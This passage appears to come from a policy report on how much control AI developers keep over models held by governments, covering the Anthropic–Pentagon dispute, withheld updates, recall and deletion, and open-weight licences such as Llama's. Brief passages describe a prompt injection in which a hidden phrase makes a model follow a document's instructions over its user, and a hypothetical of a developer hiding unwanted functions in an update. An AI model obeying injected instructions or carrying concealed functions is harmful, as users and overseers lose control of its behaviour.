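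That result favours whichever party already has what it wants, though it seems even-handed. In a dispute over a model, the developer would keep the fees it had received and the agency would keep running the model.

### One imagined surveillance programme

Suppose a developer supplies a model to a Pentagon agency through a prime contractor, and the developer's usage policy forbids mass surveillance of Americans. The agency pays the contractor $20 million a year. For one year, the agency uses 5% of its prompts to combine purchased location records with other data and build profiles of a million Americans. Assume this is legal, so the agency has broken only the developer's policy.

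The developer sees no prompts and receives no alerts. It learns of the programme two years later from a newspaper, whose source describes the profiles but provides no documents. It asks the contractor, which says it cannot discuss classified work.

The developer cannot switch the model off. It could ask the contractor to suspend the service, but the contractor has its own duty to continue performing for the agency.

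If the agency's order incorporated the usage policy, the developer can bring a contract claim and rely on *Avue* to get past the first objection. If it did not, the developer can sue the contractor for failing to pass on the policy, or sue the United States for copyright infringement if the licence made compliance with the policy a condition. The copyright claim is still in time because the programme ended less than three years ago. A takings claim would probably fail because the agency kept the weights to itself.

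To prove a breach, the developer needs the prompts, or at least testimony about them. The agency's head could claim the state-secrets privilege to keep both out of court, and the judge would probably accept the claim if the programme relied on secret intelligence methods. The developer would then have only a newspaper article based on an anonymous source, and would most likely lose. A developer whose licence uses OpenAI's published wording would also have to prove that the surveillance was intentional.

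If the judge rejected the privilege and the developer won, the court would have to choose a sum. One approach would charge for the forbidden prompts at the ordinary rate:

5% × $20 million = $1 million

But the agency has already paid for those prompts as part of its annual fee. The government would argue that it owes the developer only the extra price of permission, and point to competitors that charge nothing for such permission. If the court agreed, the developer might receive a nominal sum or the $750 minimum in statutory damages for copyright infringement. The developer would therefore most realistically recover between nothing and about $1 million, and its legal fees could easily be higher.

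The judgment would not require the agency to delete the profiles or end the programme. If the case took as long as Bitmanagement's, it would finish more than ten years after the surveillance began, and the agency would almost certainly be using a different model by then.

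## How much leverage do updates and engineering support give?

A developer that can't win in court can still withhold its next model and stop its engineers from working on the copy an agency already has. If the government has other suppliers, this probably hurts the government for about six months, the time it takes to move classified work to a competitor's model. In 2026, parts of the US government wanted Anthropic's newest model while the Pentagon was excluding the company, but the Pentagon still did not accept Anthropic's terms.

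### What a frozen copy lacks

A copy of the weights that gets no updates can still do the same work it did at first. It loses value only relative to newer models, which can do more, and an adversary may be using one of them.

People also find flaws in a model after delivery. Suppose a researcher discovers that a phrase hidden in a document makes the model ignore its user and follow the document's instructions. The developer can train its next model to resist the trick, but the agency's copy stays vulnerable. This is a serious problem for intelligence analysts, who routinely give the model text that an adversary wrote. The agency could add a filter that looks for the phrase, or fine-tune the model if its engineers can open the weights file. But it would have to learn of the flaw first, and the developer often learns sooner because it has many more users.

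A frozen copy also contains no information about events after its training, but this matters less because the agency can put recent reports into the prompt.

Engineering support covers work around the model, such as connecting it to databases, writing its standing instructions and finding out why it fails at a task. In a July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, Anthropic agreed to spend two years working on integrating and optimising AI across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic also provided this kind of support when it worked on the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

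Most integration work stays in place after the engineers leave, and much of it belongs to other companies, such as Palantir. Trade associations told the California court that their members would have to "reengineer their government offerings" to keep their Pentagon contracts without Claude. So replacing a model is expensive, but contractors bear much of the cost, and they have no say in the Pentagon's position on usage limits.

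### A new model instead of a patch

A supplier of ordinary software fixes a fault by changing some lines of code and sending out a patch. A model's behaviour depends instead on its weights, which are numbers that each contribute to many different answers, so training that corrects one behaviour can disturb others.

Anthropic replaces a Claude model instead of patching it, and the Pentagon and its cloud companies have to test each new model in full, including on tasks the old one did well.

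This arrangement weakens the threat to withhold updates. The Pentagon already expects a Claude model to run unchanged between replacements, so its current model would keep working if Anthropic didn't send another. Testing also takes time and staff, which gives the department a reason to skip some versions anyway. A competitor's model needs much the same tests, so each replacement is a convenient time to change supplier.

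Replacing the whole model does give the developer one opportunity. It can combine better abilities with stricter refusals, so an agency that wants the abilities has to accept both or keep its old copy. The Pentagon's argument about poisoned updates describes a more sinister version, in which the developer hides unwanted functions in the new model. Judge Lin answered that many defence technology vendors could try this, so the risk was not specific to Anthropic. Her answer concerns secret changes, but an openly stricter model is more realistic, and the Pentagon could decline to deploy it.

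### How quickly a copy falls behind

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give scores of 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. If an agency received GPT-5 on its release and never replaced it, its copy was 17 points behind about 13 months later:

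167 − 150 = 17

For comparison, Epoch scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8 and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) at 142.3. In 13 months, the agency's copy had therefore fallen about as far behind the frontier as GPT-4 was behind o1, which came out 21 months after it.

Epoch puts the pace since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, which gives a rough formula for any copy that was at the frontier when it arrived:

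gap in points ≈ 14 × (months since delivery ÷ 12)

Open-weight models limit this gap, because an agency can download them without any developer's cooperation. How far they trail the best closed models depends on the benchmark. Assuming a lag of 3 to 12 months, an open-weight model would have matched the August 2025 copy sometime between November 2025 and August 2026. The agency could therefore have replaced its copy with an equally capable model by September 2026, without paying for the weights.

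The table shows the gap for an agency that has a frontier model when the developer cuts the agency off. It assumes steady progress and a competitor at the frontier.

| Months after the cut-off | Keeps the frozen copy | Uses open-weight models, 3-month lag | Uses open-weight models, 12-month lag | Moves to a competitor in month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
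| 6 | 7 points | 3.5 points | 7 points | 7 points, then about 0 |
| 12 | 14 points | 3.5 points | 14 points | About 0 |
| 24 | 28 points | 3.5 points | 14 points | About 0 |

In the open-weight columns, the agency keeps its old copy until an open-weight model overtakes it.

How long the harm lasts therefore depends mostly on how long it takes to switch. Some civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. President Trump issued his order on a Friday, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. Removing a model is easier than replacing it, though. The Department of Health and Human Services was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" when it announced that it would disable Claude.

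The Pentagon took longer. Emil Michael said in September, roughly six months after the designation, that the transition was about 90% complete across its classified work. If six months is typical, the gap rises from zero to 7 points and averages 3.5 before it closes. Contractors also have to rebuild their integrations, which for some may well be the larger burden.

These numbers are only a guide, because the index does not measure classified work and averages over many abilities. If one developer's new model can do something important that no other model can, an agency without that model may suffer much more than a 3.5-point gap suggests.

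### Mythos

Anthropic had a model like that in April 2026. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which would use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. According to news reports that the California court cited, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March.

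Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) described agency heads as scrambling to work out what Mythos meant for their cyber defenses. Waiting a few months for a competitor to catch up is much less attractive when an attacker might get a similar tool first.

Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April, and the court record describes their discussions as "productive and constructive". But the Pentagon kept defending both designations and removing Claude.

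This is an imperfect test of leverage, because Anthropic doesn't seem to have withheld anything. It committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national-security customers. If it had made access to Mythos conditional on its two usage limits, the Pentagon might have accepted them, or it might have treated the offer as proof that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier.

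The episode suggests that leverage over one part of a government may not carry over to another. The White House and the agencies responsible for network security wanted Mythos, but Hegseth controlled the designations. He had publicly called his decision final, and changing it would have been embarrassing.

Mythos was more useful to Anthropic as evidence, at least in Judge Lin's court. The government's continued dealings with Anthropic did not persuade the D.C. Circuit, which described them as limited. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that description seems contrary to the facts.

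### Competitors and the Pentagon's hurry

Hegseth had good reason to tell Anthropic that the Pentagon could choose other vendors. According to Open's *The Claude War*, all four developers with July 2025 contracts were to develop agentic systems, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Because the Pentagon was paying four developers for similar work, it was largely protected against losing one of them.

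The Pentagon also wants new models quickly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *when the court said orwellian the pentagon anthropic ruling*, quotes Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum as holding that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This urgency ought to strengthen a developer that controls access to a newer model, because the Pentagon should dislike running an old one. But the post also quotes the memorandum's demand for models "free from usage policy constraints", so a developer that attaches limits gains from the urgency only if nobody else can deliver a comparable model.

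If the Pentagon made prompt delivery of new models a contract term, a developer that signed would lose even this much leverage, because holding back a model would breach the contract.

Developers would have more power if they all refused together. The agency would then have to rely on open-weight models and, given the lags assumed above, would stay 3.5 to 14 points behind until the refusal ended. Such a pact is unlikely to hold, since each developer could win a large customer by leaving it. Competitors that agree not to supply a customer also risk breaking antitrust law.

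The government can also threaten a developer that withdraws its help. Hegseth had already mentioned the Defense Production Act, and in his order of 27 February Trump wrote that Anthropic had better "be helpful during this phase out period" or face "major civil and criminal consequences". Trump probably could not have punished a company merely for declining new work, but few companies would want to test that. Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so Anthropic had given up the option of withholding help before anyone threatened the company.

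### The F-35 comparison

The Pentagon depends far more heavily on Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter. When it bought the jets, the Pentagon did not obtain all the technical data that it or another company would need to maintain them without Lockheed. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, called this a serious mistake in 2023.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in September 2023 that the F-35 fleet had been able to fly at least one of its assigned missions only about 55% of the time that March. The reasons it gave included slow repairs and maintainers' lack of technical data. From July 2023, the Pentagon refused to accept new jets for about a year because a hardware and software upgrade was not ready. The Pentagon could withhold payments from Lockheed, but it could not buy the software from anyone else.

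Like a government that buys fighter jets, an agency that holds a model's weights can't produce the next version itself. It can run and perhaps fine-tune the model, but it lacks the training data, code and experience to build a new one. Otherwise it depends much less on its supplier, because a frozen model keeps running while aircraft wear out and need parts. It can also switch suppliers faster. Replacing a fleet of fighters would take decades, whereas the Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work to other models in about half a year.

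Lockheed had an advantage because its product had no substitute, and a model developer could gain some of the same advantage over time. If an agency builds hundreds of adapters for one base model, they all become useless if it switches to another model. To avoid this dependence, the agency can keep its training examples and test questions in a form that works with any model.

Commercial leverage is also different from control over use. Lockheed's position has helped it keep maintenance work, but there is no sign that Lockheed has used it to tell the Air Force which missions to fly. Anthropic wanted something closer to that kind of control. A customer that accepts high maintenance prices may still refuse to let a supplier limit its operations.

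### When influence becomes a reason for exclusion

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation partly because Anthropic can shape how its next models behave. By that reasoning, the more an agency relies on a developer's next model, the stronger the case for excluding a developer that might make that model refuse more requests.

The Pentagon chose to lose Anthropic's updates rather than keep the company as a supplier, and the appeals court majority left it to the president and the defence secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A developer therefore can't count on a judge to agree that the risk of losing its updates outweighs the risk of keeping it as a supplier.

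It is less clear whether withholding an update would itself count as a supply-chain risk. A developer that declines to sell its next model doesn't change the agency's existing copy, so it is hard to say that the developer has manipulated anything. Even Thayer, who supports the Pentagon's position, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. A developer that knows about a dangerous flaw and offers the fix only in return for a usage limit is harder to defend, because an official could reasonably say that it was using a defect in its own product to disrupt the agency's work.

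Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises a similar question about a cloud company that threatens to cut off a service unless the government pays its bills, and considers the question unresolved. Suppliers routinely make such threats, so if a threat alone were enough for a designation, almost any supplier with bargaining power could face one.

A developer could reduce the danger by treating security fixes and new models separately in its contract. It could promise to fix serious security flaws for a fixed period, even during disputes over other matters, and reserve the right to refuse new models. It would lose some leverage, but probably the part that would be most dangerous to use. For Claude, this promise would be expensive to keep, because each fix means training, testing and delivering another complete model.

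The designation has also ended most of the leverage Anthropic had over the Pentagon. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the department set a deadline of 30 September 2026 to end all Anthropic-related activities. Unless the full D.C. Circuit or a later defence secretary reverses the exclusion, Anthropic can't bargain with the Pentagon by withholding a model the department has decided not to use.

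## Can a developer retire or recall a model that a government holds?

A developer can end a government's licence and stop supporting its copy of a model, but only whoever holds the weights can delete them. In 2026 the Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude, even though its leadership had ordered the removal and Anthropic had offered to help. Nobody has said publicly whether the copies still exist.

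### Ending the licence, the support and the file

A developer can retire a model on its own servers without anyone's permission. It announces a date, after which the servers reject requests for the model. Anthropic promises in its documentation at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and OpenAI publishes a list of shutdown dates. The developer can also reverse its decision. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days.

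OpenAI could do that because it still had the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI does not appear to have made a similar promise. Anthropic never released its Claude Gov models to the public, so it is unclear whether its promise covers them.

When a government has the copy, retirement splits into three separate acts, and the developer controls them to very different degrees.

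Ending the licence changes what the agency may lawfully do with the model, but the agency itself has to shut the model down. The developer can end the licence only if the contract allows it, for example through an expiry date or a clause about serious breaches. The government can end the contract much more easily. In its appeal brief, Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and points to ordinary procurement tools for managing them. Those tools include stop-work orders and termination for convenience, which lets the government, but not normally the supplier, end a contract when the other side has done nothing wrong.

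A developer can end support without any action by the agency, unless its contract obliges it to continue. It stops answering questions and sending new models, but the agency's copy runs as before.

Deletion requires the most cooperation. The custodian has to find the running copy, the backups, the test copies, any fine-tuned versions and anything that staff moved to another network. If a cloud company hosts the model, the agency may have to instruct that company to do the work. Even a complete deletion leaves behind what people made with the model. For example, Palantir's Maven system uses prompts and workflows that its makers built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

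### Checking that a file is gone

A holder can easily prove that it has a model's weights. The developer sends a random number, the holder combines it with the weights and returns a fingerprint of the result, and the developer compares that fingerprint with one computed from its own copy. No such test can prove that a holder lacks the weights, because a holder that has them can give a wrong answer.

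The usual substitute is a signed certificate in which an administrator lists the drives and states how staff wiped or destroyed them. The developer has to trust the administrator, and the certificate doesn't cover drives that are not on the list.

A cleared inspector could search the network for files whose fingerprints match the delivered weights. This would find forgotten backups, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the search would miss every fine-tuned copy. Few agencies would let a supplier's employee search a classified network anyway.

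Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a stricter test in 2010, for small devices with a known amount of memory. The inspector fills the whole memory with random data and then asks for a fingerprint of all of it. Applied to a 1,000-gigabyte drive that secretly kept a 140-gigabyte model, the test would leave too little room:

1,000 − 140 = 860 gigabytes

Random data can't be compressed, so the drive could not hold all 1,000 gigabytes of it or calculate the right answer. This works only if the drive has no access to other storage during the test. The test also checks only that one drive, and a second copy of the weights could be stored elsewhere.

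Encryption makes deletion easier to verify. If the weights existed only in encrypted form, with the key inside one tamper-resistant device, destroying that device would make every copy useless, including forgotten ones. The inspector would have to watch the device being destroyed instead of searching a network for copies. But this works only if nobody has ever extracted the key or the decrypted weights, and the developer has to set it up before delivery.

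A developer that suspects misuse should be careful about asking for deletion before securing the usage logs, because deletion can destroy the evidence, as it did in 4DD's dispute with the Pentagon.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The government wanted to remove Claude, so the episode shows roughly how fast a willing holder can remove a model. A developer recalling a model from a reluctant agency should expect to wait longer.

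Some civilian agencies cut off access almost at once. On 27 February, the day of President Trump's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Department of Homeland Security's leadership told staff to set up firewall blocks, which stop users from reaching a model but do not delete it.

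Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Anthropic would keep providing its services to the Pentagon for no more than six months. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, sent out the detailed order on 5 March, according to the California court, or 6 March, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. She gave the Pentagon's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same period to stop using the products in defence work.

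Only Davies could grant exemptions. According to CBS News, she would consider one only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and the applicant had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. It is not known whether she granted any.

Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. Military Times reported that some military users were stalling in March, and that others were preparing to go back to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. Staff had moved some tasks, such as searching large datasets, to Microsoft Excel. Officials who expect to need a model again soon have a reason not to delete it.

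The 180 days, counted from 6 March, ended on 2 September, but the BBC's sources said the military kept using Claude, including against Iran, until about a week before the department announced that it had stopped. One source said employees had used Anthropic's tools, including its Mythos models, throughout the dispute, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The sources are anonymous, but their accounts fit with what CBS heard about Iran in March and with the Pentagon's admission in September that the transition was unfinished.

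Anthropic doesn't seem to have caused the delay. Besides his private offers to the Pentagon, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic would work to ensure a smooth transition, as MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI* reported. Anthropic's engineers could not remove the model themselves, but they could have explained which tools depended on Claude's particular behavior or suggested what to test in a replacement. Whether the Pentagon accepted the offers is not public.

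### Stopped, but perhaps not deleted

In early October the department said it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". A spokesperson gave the same statement to MeriTalk, the trade publication that ran *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

Emil Michael was less categorical on 20 November. When CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply-chain work and the tasks that Anthropic refuses to allow, according to Freedom Bunker. He did not rule out other uses, though he may just have been speaking loosely. The Pentagon might have kept access to Mythos for finding security flaws, since in May he had called it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. One of Davies's exemptions would also explain his answer.

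Neither statement mentions the weights. A cloud company could have stopped serving Claude to Pentagon users but kept the weights for other customers or later use. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government, so intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon may still be entitled to use a copy on the same cloud. The Pentagon could also become a customer again if Anthropic's petition for a rehearing succeeds.

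According to National Law Review, contractors may have to certify that they have removed Anthropic's products. They would certify this to the government, and Anthropic has no evident right to the same assurance, even though it owns the weights. Public evidence suggests that the Pentagon has stopped most or all of its use of Claude, but what has happened to the model files is unknown.

### A dangerous flaw found after delivery

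A recall matters most when the model turns out to be dangerous. Suppose that four months after delivering a model to a government, a developer discovers that the commercial version misreads coordinates in one map format and places buildings several kilometres from where they are. The developer has good reason to think that the government's copy has the same flaw, but it can't tell whether any military unit uses that format.

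The developer could warn the prime contractor, the cloud company that hosts the model, and the agency. It would be wise to tell all three, because a contractor might withhold bad news about a product it sells. Anthropic already had a channel of sorts for Claude, since it responded to the Pentagon's feedback whenever the department tested a new model. If an enemy could exploit the flaw, the warning would have to go through classified channels, because publishing it would inform the enemy too. A company with cleared staff can send such a warning.

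Warning the customer about a flaw also carries a risk for the developer. The statute that the D.C. Circuit applied covers the danger that "any person" might manipulate a product, which would include an enemy exploiting a flaw. Davies's order had already justified removing Claude partly on the ground that adversaries "can exploit vulnerabilities". The government could therefore use an honest warning as evidence for a designation, and a nervous developer might wait until it was certain of the flaw, leaving the customer exposed in the meantime.

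The government then decides what to do. In the Pentagon, a senior official has to accept the risk of running each system and can withdraw that approval. The chief information officer can order a removal across the department, as Davies did. Unlike the developer, these officials know how people use the model, but they understand the flaw less well. In the middle of a war, they might reasonably keep the model running and tell users to check every coordinate by hand. They might also underestimate the problem, and the developer could not overrule them.

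How long a fix takes depends on which one the agency chooses:

| Response | Who has to act | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Block access to the model | The agency | Same day at the Office of Personnel Management |
| Filter the affected prompts | Whoever runs the safeguards | No public figure, probably days |
| Go back to an older model | The agency and the host | No public figure, and only if someone kept it |
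| Move to another developer's model | The agency, the host and contractors | About seven months for the Pentagon to leave Claude |
| Recertify a system after replacing it | The Pentagon's security officials | 12 to 18 months, by one contractor's estimate |

Joe Saunders, the chief executive of RunSafe Security, gave the last figure to Military Times in March. Judging by the Pentagon's seven months, he seems to have been too pessimistic, at least about most systems. Other suppliers' models may already have had some of the necessary approvals, and the tasks that staff moved to Excel did not require certifying a new model.

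Retraining the flawed model would not avoid this work, because a corrected Claude is a new model that has to go through the Pentagon's tests. The Pentagon might replace a flawed model anyway as newer ones come out, but its experience with Claude suggests that this would take much longer than the three months Judge Katsas mentioned at the May hearing. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he told Anthropic's lawyer it didn't matter whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need in three months, because AI would be "totally different" by then. In his September opinion he wrote that the department could not use systems "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny reports. He was talking about Anthropic's restrictions rather than about flaws, but if the Pentagon replaced its models every three months, it would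 also soon replace a flawed one.

When a new model fails, the best emergency replacement is often the older one, because the agency has already tested it and built tools around it. This is a reason not to delete retired models promptly, though a developer worried about misuse will want the old copies gone. Anthropic's practice of preserving weights would help a little, because Anthropic could deliver an old model again, but the agency would probably have to approve it again.

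OpenAI might be able to respond faster under its Pentagon agreement. The company says it runs the safeguards and can update them, so it could block prompts containing the faulty map format without replacing the model or waiting for an official to decide.

### Does anything oblige the agency to act?

No general rule appears to require an agency to stop using a model because its developer says it is dangerous. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA can order civilian agencies to fix known software vulnerabilities, but its orders do not cover national-security systems or Pentagon systems. The National Security Agency can issue binding directives for national-security systems, and the Pentagon has its own procedures for ordering fixes. All of these duties begin with an order from a government official. They are also better suited to software faults that are specific and usually have a patch than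 to a model that gets some coordinates wrong.

White House guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to stop using "high-impact" AI, such as a system that decides who receives a benefit, if they cannot meet minimum standards for testing and monitoring. A developer's warning might show that an agency no longer meets those standards. However, the guidance exempts national-security systems, and most of the models in this dispute run on those systems.

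Congress may require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on such reporting. Such a law could give developers some protection when they send a warning, since they could say the law required it, but it would not by itself require the Pentagon to act on the warning.

The developer's remaining option is the contract. The Pentagon would see a clause requiring an agency to shut down a model at the developer's request as the kind of veto that Hegseth rejected. It would more readily accept a clause about procedure. The agency could promise to acknowledge a safety warning within two days, have a named official decide on it within 30 days, and tell the developer's security-cleared staff the decision. The developer still couldn't recall the model, but it would know that someone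 with the power to shut it down had read the warning.

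## What control is left over open-weight models and over other states?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its only remaining control over how a government uses them is the licence. Meta's licence for Llama banned military use, but researchers linked to China's military adapted the model anyway, and Meta could do little except object. A developer that delivers closed weights to a foreign state can negotiate better terms, but they will be even harder to enforce than terms agreed with the US government.

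### What a Llama user agrees to

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* bans use of the model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and separately for weapons development. Later versions keep both bans. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) makes the use policy part of the licence, which a user accepts by clicking a button or by using the model. If the user breaks any term, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. California courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes.

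Meta's licence gives it strong rights on paper. Meta has a direct agreement with everyone who accepts the licence, whereas a developer that sells through a prime contractor may have no agreement with the agency. Meta can also demand deletion, which few governments would agree to in a negotiated contract.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the company cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded model unless the user supplies or publishes them. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies around the time Llama 2 came out.

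### ChatBIT

The best-known breach became public on 1 November 2024, when Reuters published Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), which described a model called ChatBIT. Six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had built it from the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help with intelligence work, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions.

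It is unclear how useful ChatBIT was. The researchers did not say whether the PLA had put it into service, and Reuters could not confirm its abilities. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that most models train on. That comparison is a little unfair, because the records were used only for fine-tuning, which takes far less data than training a model from scratch. But she was probably right that so few records would not teach the model much that was new.

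Besides ChatBIT, Reuters found a paper in which two researchers at a state-owned Chinese aircraft company described using Llama 2 to train airborne jamming strategies, and another about using Llama for police intelligence.

All of this came from published academic papers. If the researchers had kept quiet, Meta would probably never have known.

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It could also have terminated the licence, demanded deletion and sued in California, but it does not appear to have done so. A lawsuit would have achieved very little, because the licence is free, so Meta had lost no fee, and a Californian judge has no practical way to make a laboratory in Beijing delete a file. Meta could have refused to let the researchers download its next model from its own website, but the licence lets other users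 pass copies on.

### An exception for the United States and its allies

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national-security users (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors*, 2024). Meta's announcement, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), named 14 partner companies. Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. IBM was bringing it to national-security agencies' own data centres, where an agency could hold its own copy of the weights.

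Clegg does not mention ChatBIT. The ChatBIT report probably did not cause the change, because making arrangements with 14 companies takes longer than a weekend, but it may have affected when the change was announced.

RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, says Meta adjusted its policy, while NDTV calls the change an exception. "Exception" fits the documents better, because Meta's later *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still bans military use. In its FAQ, Meta invites government agencies to ask permission for prohibited uses and promises to consider each request individually. Meta's separate permission therefore lets an American contractor do what the policy forbids. In his post, Clegg sets no specific limits on that permission and leaves countries responsible for using AI ethically and in line with international law.

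The US military could already download the same file as the PLA, so the exception gave it no new technical power. The exception mattered because lawyers at companies such as Lockheed Martin would hesitate to approve a product built in breach of contract. The original ban may well have held back American contractors more than it did the PLA.

Meta soon extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Kaplan's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (September 2025) added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Meta said it might add further countries "in consultation with the US government". The French military's right to use Llama therefore depends on Meta's permission, and perhaps indirectly on the US government's view of France, though its copies would keep working if Meta withdrew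 that permission.

### Licences that no longer restrict use

Some newer open-weight models have no such ban in their licence. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows use for any purpose and grants an irrevocable copyright permission. Meta used the same licence for Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights released on 10 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

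OpenAI says that gpt-oss comes with a usage policy, and *Meta AI*, a page by the model-hosting company Baseten, says the same of Muse Glimmer. If a developer used such a policy to forbid military work, a user could reply that the Apache 2.0 license had already permitted it. A court would have to decide which document prevailed.

Llama 4's policy forbids users to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", a rule that Llama 2's policy did not include. An agency that trains Llama 4 to stop refusing requests therefore breaks its agreement with Meta unless it has permission. The Apache 2.0 license has no comparable rule.

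Competition helps explain why Meta gave up its stricter terms. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) describes Muse Glimmer as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Those models also make a ban aimed at the PLA less useful, because a Chinese military laboratory can now choose a strong open model from its own country.

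Meta still decides which models to publish. Its engineers distilled Muse Glimmer from the larger Muse, meaning that they trained it to imitate Muse. A developer that publishes only the smaller model can keep the more capable one on its own servers.

### Open weights in military hands

The American company EdgeRunner AI builds models that run on military users' own laptops, phones and local servers, including air-gapped ones. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, October 2025) describes fine-tuning the smaller gpt-oss model on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites, 16 times as many as ChatBIT's makers used. The paper compares the fine-tuned model with GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship, on four sets of military questions.

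On the largest set, 5,000 general questions, EdgeRunner's model had an error rate about 5% lower than GPT-5's when both ran at medium reasoning effort. On the 142 cybersecurity questions its error rate was 39% higher, but the researchers counted this as a tie because there were too few questions to distinguish the two models reliably. This weakens their claim to have matched GPT-5. The larger set may also favour EdgeRunner's model, since the company generated the questions with much the same process as its training data, although army officers checked them.

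Even so, FitzGerald and colleagues make a good case that a small open model can handle some specialist military work about as well as a much larger closed one. A military can use the open model for that work and avoid the limits a closed model's developer sets, without losing much quality.

The example also shows a gap in OpenAI's promise to keep its Pentagon work off edge devices. EdgeRunner puts an OpenAI model on such devices, with no safeguards run by OpenAI. This does not break the promise, which covers what OpenAI itself supplies under the agreement. But the promise does not ensure that OpenAI's models stay out of field hardware, because anyone can download gpt-oss for free.

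NVIDIA and Reflection, two of the Pentagon's May 2026 suppliers for classified networks, publish open models. TechSpot reports that NVIDIA's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, which the Pentagon can inspect and modify. Palantir also offers Nemotron to government agencies, according to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*.

The Pentagon doesn't need an agreement to obtain openly published weights, so it is presumably paying for help with installing and adapting them. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the Pentagon wants to avoid "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. An open model serves that aim because the Pentagon could keep running it, and hire someone else to improve it, after falling out with its developer.

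### France and Mistral

France's defence ministry notified Mistral AI, a French developer, of a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it the following month, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, runs the agreement. The agreement gives the armed forces, and research institutions and public agencies under the ministry, access to Mistral's models, products and scientists, as DefenseMirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026) reports.

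Mistral says its technology will run entirely on France's own systems, not on foreign or commercial clouds, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*. Mistral publishes the weights of some models and keeps others proprietary. If the military agreement includes the proprietary models, as seems likely, the French state will have custody of their weights, much as Los Alamos has custody of o3's. French civilian agencies have separately tested the proprietary models, in a trial planned to run until June 2026, according to the French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025).

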